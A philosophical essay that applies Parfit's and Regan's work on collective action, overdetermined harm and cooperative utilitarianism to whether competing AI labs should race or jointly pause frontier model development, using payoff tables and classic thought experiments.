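Floodwater has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. Any four of the five people available can save them all by standing on a platform, which raises a lift. One of the five could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people on her own. If the rescuers divide the credit equally, she gets credit for saving twenty lives by joining the other four, but only ten by going elsewhere. Yet the other four would have saved the miners without her, so if she joins them, the ten others die and no additional miners are saved.

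Parfit calls this the First Rescue Mission. A defender of shares could tell the fifth rescuer to subtract whatever she takes from the others' shares. The other four would have saved twenty-five lives each without her, and they save twenty each with her. She reduces their shares by twenty in total, so her net contribution is zero. That is the right answer here, but the same method fails in the Second Rescue Mission. Now only four people are available, so the miners will die if any of them leaves, and one of the four could save fifty people elsewhere. Her share of the miners is only twenty-five, so by this count she should leave, and fifty more people die than if she had stayed. She could avoid this by adding to her share the seventy-five lives that the others can save only with her help. But then each of the four counts as saving all hundred miners, and the lives are no longer divided into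 shares.

Parfit concludes that an agent should compare only what would happen if she did each act. An act benefits people, in the sense that matters morally, only if they would have been worse off without it. Suppose a doctor can save either J's life or K's arm. If someone else will certainly save J if she doesn't, but nobody else can save K's arm, she should save the arm.

Regan makes the same case with larger groups. A hundred agents can produce a benefit worth 110 if at least sixty take part, and anyone who stays out can produce a separate benefit worth 1. Ninety-nine are already taking part. If Jones joins them, his share is 1.1, so he joins, and the world loses the 1 he could have produced. Now suppose the joint benefit is worth only 50 and exactly fifty-nine others are taking part. Jones's share would be about 0.83, so he stays out to produce his 1, and the group fails to produce the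 50.

Some act-utilitarians, including Peter Singer, have wanted to divide the credit for a joint benefit because the benefit otherwise seems unconnected to anything anyone did. Regan answers that it is connected to what all the agents did together, and that nobody has to allocate it. An agent needs to know only which acts are open to him and how good the future would be after each one.

A lab can repeat Jones's second error. In the three-lab example, suppose B is holding back, C is racing, and A, if it races, could use its models to develop medicines worth an extra 2. If A joins B instead, common value is 7, which is 3 better than if everyone raced. A's half of that gain is 1.5, less than the 2 from the medicines, so A will race if it counts only its share. The world then gets 4 (2 from the race plus 2 from the medicines) instead of 7.

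### When either lab's racing would be enough

X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made a difference to whether he died, because the other would have killed him anyway. By the test that gave the right answer about the miners, neither X nor Y harmed him. If an act's effects can make it wrong only when the act itself makes things worse, then neither acted wrongly, which Parfit considers absurd.

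Two labs could be in the same position. Suppose A and B are racing to build similar models, and either model would cause the same disaster at the same time:

| | Lab B holds back | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Lab A races** | 0 | 0 |

If both labs race, the outcome is worth 0, and it would still be worth 0 if only one of them stopped. In the three-lab example, by contrast, a lab that held back alone made things worse. The disaster here is overdetermined, meaning that each lab's racing was enough to cause it. Both labs still satisfy act consequentialism, because neither had a better act available.

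Parfit answers that an act which harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that *together* harm people. X and Y together killed the man, so both acted wrongly, and A and B together caused the disaster. Parfit thinks any plausible moral theory has to accept this, whether or not it is consequentialist.

Parfit then needs a way to decide who belongs to the group. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with the death. So Parfit specifies that the group that together harms people is the *smallest* one whose members could have spared them the harm by all acting otherwise. X and Y form such a group without Astaire, so he isn't part of it.

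He tests the rule on two cases of poisoning. In one, X tricks a man into drinking poison that will kill him painfully within minutes, and Y kills him painlessly before it takes effect. The man would have lived only if both had acted differently, so X and Y together harmed him. In the other, killing the poisoned man is Y's only way to save somebody else, and Y does it only because he knows the man is about to die anyway. If X hadn't used the poison, Y would have left the man alone. The smallest "group" is therefore X by himself, and Y did what he ought to do.

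### When a third lab would race anyway

Suppose a third lab, C, is also racing, and its model would be enough to cause the disaster too. The outcome would have been better only if A, B and C had all held back, so by Parfit's rule the responsible group is now all three. A and B can't excuse themselves by pointing out that C would have raced anyway, because that adds C to the group without removing either of them.

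The answer changes if A and B are racing only because C is. They would then have held back if C had, so C alone is the smallest group, as X was in the second poisoning. A lab that uses this defence must show that it would have stopped if its rival had. If every lab would have stopped as soon as any other did, each could have prevented the disaster by itself, so all of them acted wrongly even under act consequentialism.

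The rule gives a stranger result if C is idle but ready to start racing as soon as A and B stop. The disaster would then have happened even if A and B had held back, so they aren't a group whose restraint would have prevented it. Adding C to the group hardly helps, because C hasn't raced. A and B therefore share responsibility only if their replacement has already started racing. It is hard to see why this difference should matter so much, since A and B could have achieved nothing by stopping in either case.

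Another difficulty arises if the disaster requires only two labs to race and all three do. Any two of them could have prevented it by holding back, so there are three smallest groups instead of one. Parfit notices the same problem in a Third Rescue Mission, where five people stand on a platform that needs only four. He answers that someone who believes a group that benefits others is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. He states this only for groups that do good. A matching principle for groups that do harm would let a lab race whenever it believed that enough others were already racing.

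Parfit has a separate principle for coordination problems, such as the original three-lab example. Under this principle, someone who chose the best act available to him may still have failed to do what he ought. He should have asked whether he belonged to a group that could have done better, and he should have persuaded its members to do so if he could. This applies to a lab that raced without approaching its rivals. But it gives no ground for criticising a lab that couldn't have persuaded them, and the three-lab example assumes that none could. For harder cases, Parfit refers readers to Regan.

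### Whether the group is what does the harm

The philosopher Frank Jackson objected that a consequentialist has no grounds for condemning both killers. If X shoots, he and Y kill the man together, and if X refrains, Y kills him alone. The only difference is who does the killing, and consequentialists are supposed to be indifferent to that. Ben Eggleston defended Parfit against Jackson, but argued that Parfit has to treat taking part as morally important in itself, which is inconsistent with his reasons for rejecting shares.

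Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, tries to keep Parfit's verdict without giving any weight to mere participation. He first points out that the pair of killers doesn't clearly harm the victim by Parfit's own test, which compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. To test whether X's shot did harm, we imagine that X doesn't shoot and change nothing else, so Y still shoots. To test the pair of shots, Parfit imagines that neither man shoots. But the pair would also have been absent if only one of them had shot, which is a smaller change from what happened, and the victim would still have died. Petersson concludes that there may be no definite answer to who harmed the victim in such cases, so membership of a harmful group can't be what makes each shot wrong.

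He suggests that the two shots are alike in that each started a process that would have killed the man unless something else killed him first. He calls this a causal tendency, meaning a tendency of that particular shot, not a statistic about shootings in general. A consequentialist could count an act's tendency to cause a harmful event against it, even if the event would have happened without the act.

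Petersson also uses the idea to explain who belongs to the group. He thinks the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland may well have been overdetermined, so that each fisherman could truthfully say the cod would have vanished just as fast without him. Each fisherman still counts among those responsible because his fishing tended to wipe out the cod, not because he belonged to a fishermen's union. The idea also applies to events that aren't actions. If a man eats bad salmon and then has a brain haemorrhage that kills him just when the poison would have, the poisoning and the haemorrhage were both bad for him, though neither was part of a joint activity.

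This works better for labs than the smallest-group rule. A and B each started something that would have led to disaster whether C was racing, waiting or absent, so C's readiness to replace them no longer clears them. It is less clear why a consequentialist should care about a tendency that left nobody worse off. Petersson raises this question himself, and he claims only that people who share Parfit's verdict are committed to something like this, not that such tendencies do make acts wrong. He also allows other effects to outweigh a tendency. If X's bullet would also save someone's life, and X has no other way to save it, X is right to fire. By the same reasoning, a lab certain of disaster either way could be right to race for whatever good its model would do before the disaster, unless it could do that good without the danger.

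### Ignoring small chances

Labs usually believe that their restraint would very probably, but not certainly, achieve nothing, and then act as though the small remaining chance were zero. Parfit illustrates this mistake with voting. On one estimate, a voter in a large, closely divided American state has a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. Since there were about two hundred million Americans at the time, the expected benefit of voting is twice the average benefit to each American of having the better president. Voting is therefore worthwhile if that average benefit is more than half the burden of voting.

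Parfit also considers engineers who ignore any risk of one in a million or less. If each of many components in many reactors has a one in a million chance each day of failing catastrophically, it won't be long before one does. A small chance matters when the stakes are high or when people take the same chance many times, and both may be true of training a frontier model.

Suppose a lab is deciding whether to delay its next model by three months. These numbers are invented:

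| Possible effect of the delay | Chance | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents a catastrophe that would kill 100 million people | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 lives saved |
| It causes such a catastrophe by giving a careless rival the lead | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 lives lost |
| It postpones medical advances that would save 2,000 people | Certain | 2,000 lives lost |

On balance, the delay saves 3,000 lives in expectation, although it will almost certainly prevent nothing. But if the delay's chance of causing a catastrophe is also 1 in 10,000, the first two rows cancel out and the lab should go ahead. A lab therefore can't defend racing just by saying that its restraint is unlikely to matter. Both the lab and people who use tiny chances to argue for restraint have to compare the chance of doing good with the chance of doing harm.

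Many consequentialists think sums like this show why individuals should do their part in large groups. In *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, Hedden sets out Shelly Kagan's version, which concerns factory-farmed chicken. One purchase probably has no effect on how many chickens farmers raise. But suppose that every T purchases lead farmers to raise about T more chickens. A shopper who doesn't know which purchase will trigger the next increase has a 1 in T chance of causing about T more chickens to suffer, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is the suffering of about one chicken. Kagan thinks the expected effect of a single act is roughly the average effect of all such acts.

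Mark Budolfson replies that supply chains contain buffers, such as a wholesaler who can sell unsold meat to a dog-food manufacturer. He imagines that Richard prints 20,000 T-shirts every month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. Richard will print 25,000 next month if he sells more than 18,000 this month. The threshold is precise, but a given customer has practically no chance of being the one who crosses it. The expected effect of buying a shirt is therefore close to zero, far below the average effect.

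Julia Nefsky also doubts the standard argument. Hedden reports that she accuses Kagan of simply dismissing the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, but removing enough grains does. Perhaps many people can likewise turn a good outcome into a bad one without any single act making it worse. If so, there may be no threshold that anyone has a chance of crossing.

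Hedden replies to Budolfson that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them. Each act is then less likely to have an effect, but any effect it has will usually be correspondingly larger. A farmer who ignores a small fall in profits this year may still have less to invest next year, or may move into another business. The T-shirt case is persuasive because Budolfson tells us exactly how many shirts Richard sells and when he'll print more. Shoppers don't know this much about chicken sales, and Hedden doubts that even industry experts do.

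He replies to the worry about heaps that how bad things are matters, not whether they count as "bad". If every outcome in a series were exactly as good as the one before it, the last would be exactly as good as the first. So if the last is worse, at least one step must have made a difference, even if nobody can tell which. He concedes that successive outcomes might instead be on a par, meaning that neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. Even then, he thinks we can condemn most of the acts in question by using a suitable decision theory.

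Hedden admits that people may have less reason to act when they have good evidence about the thresholds, as voters do when polls show that an election is one-sided. Labs may have such evidence about a common slowdown, because they are few and watch each other closely. If the slowdown would need four labs and only one is interested, that lab may know that it is almost as far from the threshold as Richard's customers are. But it is as ignorant as Kagan's shopper about how capable a model has to be, or how hurried its testing, before a catastrophe becomes likely. It therefore can't assume that its own training run adds nothing to the danger.

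### Ignoring small and imperceptible effects

An act may also be certain to affect many people, each by an amount that seems too small to count. Parfit describes commuters who drive to work instead of taking the bus. Each driver saves herself some time but delays a hundred others by twenty seconds each, which adds up to over half an hour. If most people drive to save time, everyone has a long journey every day.

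Suppose there are forty-one labs, and each can release a model two weeks early. Each early release leads every other lab to cut one day of safety testing to keep up. A lab that considers its rivals one at a time will find that its early release has almost no effect on any one of them. But its rivals lose forty days of testing in total, while it gains fourteen days. If all the labs release early, each loses forty days of testing.

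Parfit thinks even effects too small for anyone to notice can matter. He imagines a thousand wounded men lying in the desert with a painful thirst, and a thousand people who each have a pint of water. If the people pour their pints into a cart, the men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint. Once a hundred people have contributed, none of the men could notice the difference one more pint makes. If unnoticeable effects didn't count, nobody else would have any reason to contribute.

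Parfit shows what is wrong with this by adding the pints one at a time. If a man's pain can't become less bad unless he could notice the change, then his thirst is at least as bad after 101 pints as after 100, and so on up to 1,000. If "at least as bad as" carries over from step to step, a whole pint does no more for him than a tenth of a pint, which is absurd. Parfit therefore rejects the assumption and accepts that pain can get better or worse by an amount nobody can notice.

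Parfit makes the same point about harm with his Harmless Torturers. Each of a thousand torturers used to turn a switch a thousand times on his own victim. Now each presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, though no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Labs could similarly make what people read less reliable. If many models each add a small amount of convincing falsehood, readers may be unable to notice what any one model has added, even if together the models leave them unable to trust anything.

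Parfit could explain why each torturer acts wrongly by adding up the tiny amounts of pain that torturer causes. In *Reasons and Persons* he prefers to appeal to what the torturers do together, because many people doubt that pain can get unnoticeably worse. He imagines a morning when only one torturer comes to work and presses his button once, with the victims already in fairly severe pain from natural causes. Many people think this torturer does nothing wrong. If they are right, the effects of a single press can't explain why pressing the button is wrong on other days.

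Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, agrees that we shouldn't ignore such acts but argues that Parfit's explanation is too simple to apply to real cases. Parfit treats pain as the standard example of harm, assumes that everyone knows which acts produced it, and asks only whether an act causes harm. Real cases usually involve risks whose causes are hard to trace. About 400,000 American servicemen were exposed to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962, but when she wrote, courts had awarded benefits to only ten men. The government argued that a single exposure did no perceptible harm, and that the many other exposures needed for perceptible harm hadn't occurred. A lab blamed for its part in a joint disaster could make the same defence.

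She would say instead that each act does harm by raising the probability of injury, as when engineers estimate that one rad of radiation causes about 0.0002 cancers. A torturer who causes no noticeable pain still brings his victim closer to the point where the next jolt will hurt. This account suits labs well, because they can estimate how much a training run adds to a risk without knowing which other runs will contribute. But it doesn't solve the problem of the two killers, because if B's model is certain to cause the disaster, A's model doesn't raise the risk.

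Shrader-Frechette also describes a Michigan case over the drug DES, in which nobody could establish which manufacturer had supplied which victim. The court divided liability by market share. Dividing responsibility into shares can be a sensible way to assign compensation after harm is done, even though it is a bad way to decide what to do beforehand.

### Why Parfit changed his mind

In his 1988 draft *What We Together Do*, Parfit concludes that he had been mistaken about the effects of sets of acts, and writes that "we never need to appeal to these effects". He still thinks small chances and tiny effects matter, and he now uses them to explain the cases that he had thought required an appeal to the group.

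Like Regan, Parfit holds that whether an act is objectively right depends on the facts, but he adds that an act is subjectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given what he has reason to believe. Blame depends on the subjective sense. In his book, Parfit argued that because X and Y acted wrongly together, each of them acted wrongly. He now thinks that, in the objective sense, they acted wrongly together but neither did so individually. These claims are consistent, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. An act consequentialist can therefore say that the labs act wrongly together when they all race, even if each is making its best response to the others.

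Whether X and Y are to blame is a further question, which Parfit answers by looking at each man's own act:

- If neither knew about the other, each had every reason to believe that he was killing someone, so each acted wrongly in the ordinary sense.
- If they planned it together, each made it likelier that the other would shoot by agreeing to the plan, so his agreement was wrong because of its own effects.
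- If there was the slightest chance that the other wouldn't shoot, each should have held his fire, since that could do no harm and might have saved a life.
- If each was certain that the other would shoot, and they hadn't planned it, their motives may still deserve blame, but neither made things worse.

Only the last of these requires an appeal to the group, and it will seldom describe labs accurately. A and B may have encouraged each other to race, and each can rarely be certain what the other will do. Suppose, in the table where either model would cause the disaster, that restraint itself reduces common value by 0.1. A should then hold back if there's more than a 1 per cent chance that B will, because a 1 per cent chance of gaining 10 has an expected value of 0.1.

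Any downside to restraint changes the kind of problem the labs face. Parfit pictures outcomes as a landscape in which higher ground is better. When either lab's racing is enough for disaster and restraint has no downside, the labs are in a flat valley, where one lab can change course alone without making the outcome better or worse. In the three-lab example, labs that all race are on a lower peak, where any lab that changes course alone makes the outcome worse. Even a small downside to restraint turns the flat valley into a lower peak too. Parfit concludes that he was wrong to treat overdetermined harms and coordination problems as different in kind.

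He thinks that act consequentialists can usually solve coordination problems without a new theory, because one outcome stands out. Suppose two rescuers must choose the same one of three plans without communicating. They save nine people if both choose the first plan, ten if both choose the second or both choose the third, and nobody if they choose differently. Each should choose the first plan, because it stands out as the only one that saves a different number from the others. When a single outcome is best, as in the three-lab example, it is the obvious one to aim for. As with Mackie's argument, rival labs may not trust one another enough for this to work.

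As for tiny effects, Parfit now trusts his judgement that the lone torturer acts wrongly. He replaces the lone torturer with a torturer's innocent nephew, who is about to press the button when he learns that the machines are already half primed. Parfit argues that it can't matter whether other torturers or a flash of lightning primed them, because the victims will feel the same either way. It also shouldn't matter to someone with a pint of water whether the water already in the cart came from other people or from rain.

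Parfit also argues that the appeal to groups implicitly depends on the appeal to single acts. We have to identify the group's members by asking whose acts had real effects, however small, and judge the strength of each member's reasons by how much his own act adds. Thinking about the group may still help psychologically, since a driver with a faulty exhaust may not feel that his act is serious until he remembers what all such drivers do to a city. His preferred remedy is to imagine all the effects of one's own act falling on a single person. The lab that deprived forty rivals of a day of testing each could imagine that it had deprived one rival of forty days.

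The reversal is convincing where labs are uncertain or their effects add up, because a lab's own act then gives it enough reason to hold back. It offers much less where each lab is sure that the others will race and restraint has a downside. Parfit can say that the labs together act wrongly, but he accepts that this guides nobody's choice, since only individuals make decisions. He denies that a group's decision is anything more than the decisions of its members. On that view a lab is itself only a group, and its executives and researchers have to decide whether to hold back.

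## The view that each lab should do its part with the willing

Even if only individuals make decisions, the people who run a lab still need a way to decide what to do when good results depend on several labs' actions. The economist Roy Harrod suggested one in "Utilitarianism Revised". Some practices, such as keeping promises, do a lot of good when people generally follow them. Harrod thought that a person in a society where people generally don't follow such a practice should ask whether it would still do more good than harm if only conscientious people followed it. These people need not be perfectly conscientious, he wrote, only "sufficiently moral to act disinterestedly in this kind of case".

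Harrod called this his second refinement of utilitarianism. His first, a version of "What if everyone did that?", is much better known. Regan thought philosophers had neglected the second, and he tried to make it precise with cooperative utilitarianism. Jonathan Harrison, one of the few who had noticed Harrod's second refinement, dismissed it as either circular or self-contradictory. His objection is understandable, because if A should hold back only if B will, and B should hold back only if A will, neither seems able to decide first.

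### A guarantee for groups of any size

Regan's individual test covers one agent who satisfies a theory, and his group test covers everyone satisfying it at once. Most real industries fall between these cases. Suppose A and B satisfy some theory while C races regardless. The group test guarantees nothing here, because C hasn't satisfied the theory. The individual test guarantees only that A and B are each doing their best given what the other two labs do. A and B can meet that standard by racing too, for a common value of 4, although together they could have reached 7.

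Regan therefore looks for an adaptable theory. However many agents satisfy such a theory, they are sure to produce the best results they can as a group, given how everyone else behaves.

Such a theory passes both of the original tests. When everyone satisfies it, the group includes everyone, so they get the best results that any pattern could produce. As Regan proved with Smith, each member of a group that gets its best results is giving a best response, so nobody who satisfies the theory could have done better by acting differently. An adaptable theory would never require a lab to make the world worse, as COP does when A holds back alone.

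### Why judging acts isn't enough

Regan proves that no theory can be adaptable if it judges agents only by acts such as pushing a button or training a model. He calls such theories "exclusively act-oriented". They include act consequentialism, rule-utilitarianism and utilitarian generalization. The proof uses Whiff and Poof, who get 10 if both push, 6 if neither does and 0 if only one does:

1. Suppose that a theory, T, is adaptable and judges agents only by whether they push. Suppose also that Poof doesn't push.
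2. T must then allow Whiff at least one act: pushing, not pushing, or either. Whiff satisfies T by doing any act it allows, whatever his reasons.
3. Because T is adaptable, it passes the individual test, so every act it allows must be a best response. With Poof not pushing, the outcome is worth 0 if Whiff pushes and 6 if he doesn't. T can therefore allow only not pushing.
4. So when Poof doesn't push, Whiff satisfies T simply by not pushing. By the same reasoning, when Whiff doesn't push, Poof satisfies T simply by not pushing.
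5. When neither pushes, then, both satisfy T. They get 6 but could have got 10, so T fails the group test and isn't adaptable after all.

To pass the individual test, T has to require a best response. But because T judges only acts, it can't require anything more, and two agents stuck at the outcome worth 6 are both giving a best response.

For the same reason, when all three labs race, they all satisfy any theory of this kind that passes the individual test.

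Better information wouldn't help. Suppose a theory requires each lab to consult its own infallible adviser, who works out the lab's best response, and to follow the advice. If all three labs race, each adviser correctly recommends racing. All three labs comply, and common value is still 4.

Regan admits that a contrived theory can escape the proof. Such a theory might require Whiff to push if Poof does, and otherwise to refrain while thinking of a larger number than any Poof thinks of, with the same rule for Poof. They can't both think of the larger number, so they can't both satisfy the theory unless both push. Nobody would take this theory seriously, but it shows that a plausible one needs some further requirement that all the agents can meet at once and that leads them to the better result.

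Regan's book was reviewed in law as well as philosophy, including in Sumner's *Utilitarianism Reformed* (1982) in the Michigan Law Review. Sobel's *Utilitarianism and Cooperation* (1985) discusses a complaint by another reviewer, Raymond Frey, that Regan never defines exactly which theories count as exclusively act-oriented. His proof therefore may not cover every earlier theory, and R. M. Hare's two-level theory is a possible exception. Sobel thinks it is easy to resolve this by checking the few theories the proof might miss, and he notes that Hare's passes neither test.

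Another solution is to give duties to groups as well as individuals. Sobel describes such a theory by Earl Conee, in which every group of agents ought to do the best it can. If all three labs race, each has made its best response to the others, but together they have failed in a duty, because they got 4 when they could have got 10. Sobel points out that a theory can pass both tests much more easily this way. But a group that can't make decisions can't act on its duty, and each lab still doesn't know what to do.

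In *Doing Wrong with Others*, Baum (2025) proposes a version of act consequentialism designed for several agents at once. He argues that if everyone acts rightly by its standard, they are sure to get the best results in a broad class of cases, though not in all. He thinks consequentialists can accept the exceptions.

### What doing one's part involves

In Regan's theory, each agent should cooperate with whoever else is cooperating to produce the best results possible given what non-cooperators do. Pushing the right button isn't enough to count as cooperating. If Whiff and Poof are both selfish, and each pushes because he wrongly thinks it will benefit him, they get 10 but haven't cooperated. Similarly, two labs that stop training because both have run out of chips haven't cooperated.

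Cooperators share a goal and understand the situation, and each knows this about the others. In principle, each could also have beliefs about the others' beliefs about its own beliefs, and so on without end. Regan requires only the first few levels of these beliefs, as long as nobody has a false belief at a higher level. He doesn't require an agreement, since people who understand and trust one another can often coordinate without one.

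An agent who wants to cooperate must first find out whom to cooperate with. Regan sketches five steps:

1. Be ready to do your part in the best pattern for the group of willing agents, whoever they turn out to be.
2. Find out which other agents are willing and able to do the same.
3. Find out what everyone else will do, or how they would react to what the group does.
4. Work out which pattern of acts by the willing would have the best results, given what the others do.
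5. Do your part in that pattern.

The theory is objective, so an agent satisfies it only by getting all of this right. It doesn't matter how the agent arrived at the right beliefs, so even a lucky guess about a rival would count.

An agent can complete the steps even if nobody else is willing. It then forms a group of one, and the best pattern for that group is its own best response to what everyone else does. Regan quotes the philosopher Colin Strang on a lifeboat that needs a crew of two. Nobody expects a lone volunteer to crew it by himself, but he can still offer to help and stand ready.

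Agents who satisfy the theory are all ready to take part, and they correctly identify one another as the willing. They share the same correct view of what the others will do, so they arrive at the same best pattern. Each then does its part, and the group gets the best results open to it, which is why the theory is adaptable. This sketch assumes that no two patterns tie for best and that the willing can recognise one another without circular reasoning, which Regan needed a far more detailed procedure to prove.

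An act-utilitarian takes everyone else's behaviour as given, while someone who follows COP ignores it. A cooperative utilitarian takes only the non-cooperators' behaviour as given and treats the other cooperators as partners. Regan compares cooperators to singers who listen and tune to one another instead of just singing their written parts.

### The three labs again

The table gives the common value in the three-lab example when different numbers of labs satisfy each theory and any others race regardless:

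| Labs that satisfy the theory | Act consequentialism | COP | Cooperative utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A, B and C** | 10 or 4 | 10 | 10 |
| **A and B** | 7 or 4 | 7 | 7 |
| **A only** | 4 | 2 | 4 |

If all three labs are willing, it is best for all of them to hold back. If only A and B are willing, they get 7 if both hold back, 2 if only one does and 4 if neither does, so both should hold back. If only A is willing, A should race, as it should under act consequentialism. Only cooperative utilitarianism guarantees the best available result in every row.

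When C holds out, A restrains itself because B is willing and two labs are enough to make restraint worthwhile. The other theories would give A different reasons. A isn't pretending that C will comply, as it would under COP, or waiting to learn what B will finally do, which its best response depends on.

A holdout isn't necessarily racing. Suppose C is racing, only A is willing to cooperate, and B has no interest in cooperating but has run out of chips. B is in effect holding back, so A should hold back too, which gives an outcome worth 7 instead of 2. If C would stop once both A and B had stopped, A and B should value their joint restraint at 10, even if neither could influence C alone.

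A lab that says "they will race anyway" is claiming to be A in the bottom row. Under cooperative utilitarianism, it may race on that ground only if it is ready to stop with others and is right that no other lab is ready to do the same. Expecting its rivals to race isn't enough, since a rival may be racing only because it has no partner to stop with.

### When doing one's part means racing

So far, doing one's part with at least one other lab has always meant holding back. It doesn't have to. Suppose we change the common value when two labs hold back from 7 to 3, perhaps because a single lab that raced on would gain a dangerous lead:

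| Labs holding back | Original value | Changed value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| One | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 7 | 3 |
| All three | 10 | 10 |

If all three labs are willing, they should still all hold back. But if C is a holdout, A and B get 3 by both holding back and 4 by both racing, so both should race. They are as willing to cooperate as before, and racing is now their part in the best pattern open to them.

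After the change, a lab still does best to race if both others race, and to hold back otherwise. So if A and B hold back while C races, A and B each satisfy act consequentialism, because the value would fall from 3 to 2 if only one of them resumed racing. They are stuck with too much restraint, just as labs that all race are stuck with too little. COP also requires A and B to hold back, but under cooperative utilitarianism they must resume together.

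A and B should hold back if restraint by two labs is worth more than 4 and race if it is worth less. Anthropic's argument that a lone pause would let the least careful developers set the pace might also apply to a pause by two labs, if the third were strong enough. But A and B both profit from speed, so they should be suspicious if they easily agree that their joint restraint would be worth only 3. Even if they are right about the value, they must remain ready to stop as soon as C will.

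### Whether a lab could follow the procedure

In Regan's full procedure, agents check one another's reasoning, drop anyone who has made a mistake, work out the best pattern of behavior for those who are left, and check again. He says that in theory everyone who faces a moral decision has to do this, but in practice of course they don't.

In practice, a lab could go through the five steps once, using its best estimates. Regan points out that it needn't identify every willing agent. If similar agents are interchangeable, the lab only has to estimate how many are willing and what the rest will do. With three labs, this is hardly more complicated than common-sense reasoning. Harrod thought moral people made implicit calculations of this kind even in everyday life.

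A lab that takes the short cut may fail to satisfy the theory because it hasn't noticed a partner's miscalculation. Regan concedes that an act-utilitarian with a good rule of thumb is more likely to satisfy act-utilitarianism than someone taking the short cut is to satisfy his theory. He replies that satisfying his theory guarantees more, and that failing to satisfy it often does no harm. For example, if A wrongly takes B for a willing partner, no harm results as long as B holds back anyway. Still, adaptability is a guarantee for labs that get everything right, and it doesn't establish how well labs would do if they made mistakes while trying to follow the theory.

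A lab may also be unable to form the beliefs it needs. If A has no good evidence about whether B is willing, it is hard to see how A could be obliged to believe correctly that B is. Regan answers that every objective theory has this problem. Act consequentialism, for example, says an agent ought to do the act with the best results, even when nobody could tell which act that is. For Regan, the obligation depends on whether the agent *could* do the act, or hold the belief, if someone pointed it out.

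Portmore (2013), in *Consequentialism and Coordination Problems*, takes the objection further, crediting it to a philosopher named Barley. He imagines an infant who can push a button but lacks the concepts to think about patterns of behaviour, and someone whose brain a mad neuroscientist has wired so that he can't form the required belief. They can't be obliged to believe what they are incapable of believing. Regan could exclude the infant, since he thinks anyone who meets the minimum standards for moral agency can form the required beliefs, but the neuroscientist's victim is harder to exclude. Neither case is much like a lab, which employs plenty of people who can understand what a joint pause would involve.

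In a version of the problem that fits labs better, Regan supposes that Poof would become unwilling if Whiff believed he was willing, and willing if Whiff believed he wasn't. Whatever Whiff believes about Poof will then be false, so Whiff can't satisfy the theory. A lab might behave like this if it kept to a pause only while its rivals distrusted it and watched it closely, and cheated as soon as they relaxed.

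Regan calls such cases pathological. He suggests either denying that an agent with this disposition is a real cooperator or requiring agents to satisfy the theory only when they can. He worries that excluding Poof is unfair if Poof does cooperate. That worry seems misplaced for a lab that would cheat as soon as others trusted it, since nobody should make a plan that depends on its restraint.

### When the procedure itself does harm

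Regan's tests count the results of the acts agents choose, but not the results of how they choose them. This makes no difference to theories that judge only acts, but it matters for cooperative utilitarianism because following its procedure takes time and could have other effects. In Regan's example, a mad telepath monitors Whiff's thoughts and will blow up Macy's department store if Whiff uses the procedure, yet the theory still requires Whiff to use it.

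Whiff could first use the theory to choose how to decide about the button. He would conclude that he should use a method other than the theory, such as flipping a coin. But the telepath might also object to his using the theory to make that choice, and he would face the same problem if he used the theory to decide how to make it.

Regan argues that no theory can avoid this problem. A theory that judges only acts can't be adaptable, and one that requires more than acts can lead to disaster if a telepath punishes people for meeting the extra requirement. He thinks his own theory comes closest to the ideal, because mad telepaths are rare and the drawbacks of thinking are usually small compared with the benefits of coordination. In practice, anyone who tries to follow a theory has to think about it, and a telepath could punish that too.

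Portmore objects that if using a procedure is a voluntary choice, no consequentialist should require it when it would be disastrous. He also doubts that adaptability is worth having, since a theory can be adaptable in Regan's sense even if the people who satisfy it blow up a department store in the process. A theory could instead require the procedure only when its good effects outweigh its bad ones. Portmore grants that this might have problems too. One is that a theory with this exception is no longer sure to be adaptable, which was the reason for requiring a procedure.

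For labs, the likely drawbacks of asking are more ordinary. It might take months to find out whether a rival would join a pause, while training continued and the danger grew. A lab might also have to reveal plans that the rival could exploit. A sensible lab would weigh these drawbacks before it began. They are a reason to avoid long inquiries with little chance of success, but hardly a reason not to ask at all when a joint pause might be worth 10 instead of 4.

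### Whether this is act consequentialism after all

Sobel raises a different doubt. He thinks that when the others' behaviour is held fixed, any one agent should do the same thing under both theories. Under either theory, A should race if B and C are racing and hold back if they are holding back. Sobel recommends that anyone who doubts this look for a counterexample. If he is right, then once a lab knows exactly what the others will do, cooperative utilitarianism gives it no better guidance about whether to train its next model.

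The theories differ in which patterns of action allow *everyone* to satisfy them. If three labs race, they can all satisfy act consequentialism, but they can't all satisfy cooperative utilitarianism. Sobel suggests that this difference might matter to a utilitarian God choosing a law for his subjects, but he leaves open whether it should matter to anyone else.

Sobel also distinguishes two guarantees. The first, which Regan's theory provides, is that the results would be best if everyone satisfied the theory. The second is that the results would be best if everyone did what would satisfy the theory *in their actual circumstances*. Sobel argues that no theory that passes the individual test can provide the second. Suppose all three labs are racing and none is willing to stop. If A alone became a cooperative utilitarian, it would have to race, since the other two are holdouts. The same is true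 of B and C. So if each lab did what the theory would require in its actual circumstances, all three would keep racing.

This is a real limit, but Regan can still say what is wrong with those labs. None of them was ready to cooperate, so none satisfied his theory, even though each acted as it would have if it had been ready. If neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would stop even with a willing partner, he can therefore agree with Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, that neither is acting responsibly, without claiming that either could have improved matters by stopping alone.

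Regan shows that act consequentialists can't gain this advantage by adding "follow cooperative utilitarianism" to the list of acts open to a lab. If B and C are racing and unwilling to stop, A gets 4 whether it follows the procedure or simply races, so it can satisfy act consequentialism without following the procedure. The same holds for B and C, so all three can race and still satisfy act consequentialism. Requiring each lab to perform the act the procedure would have selected fails for the same reason. A lab's readiness to cooperate matters because it changes what the other labs ought to do, and merely happening to perform the right act doesn't have that effect.

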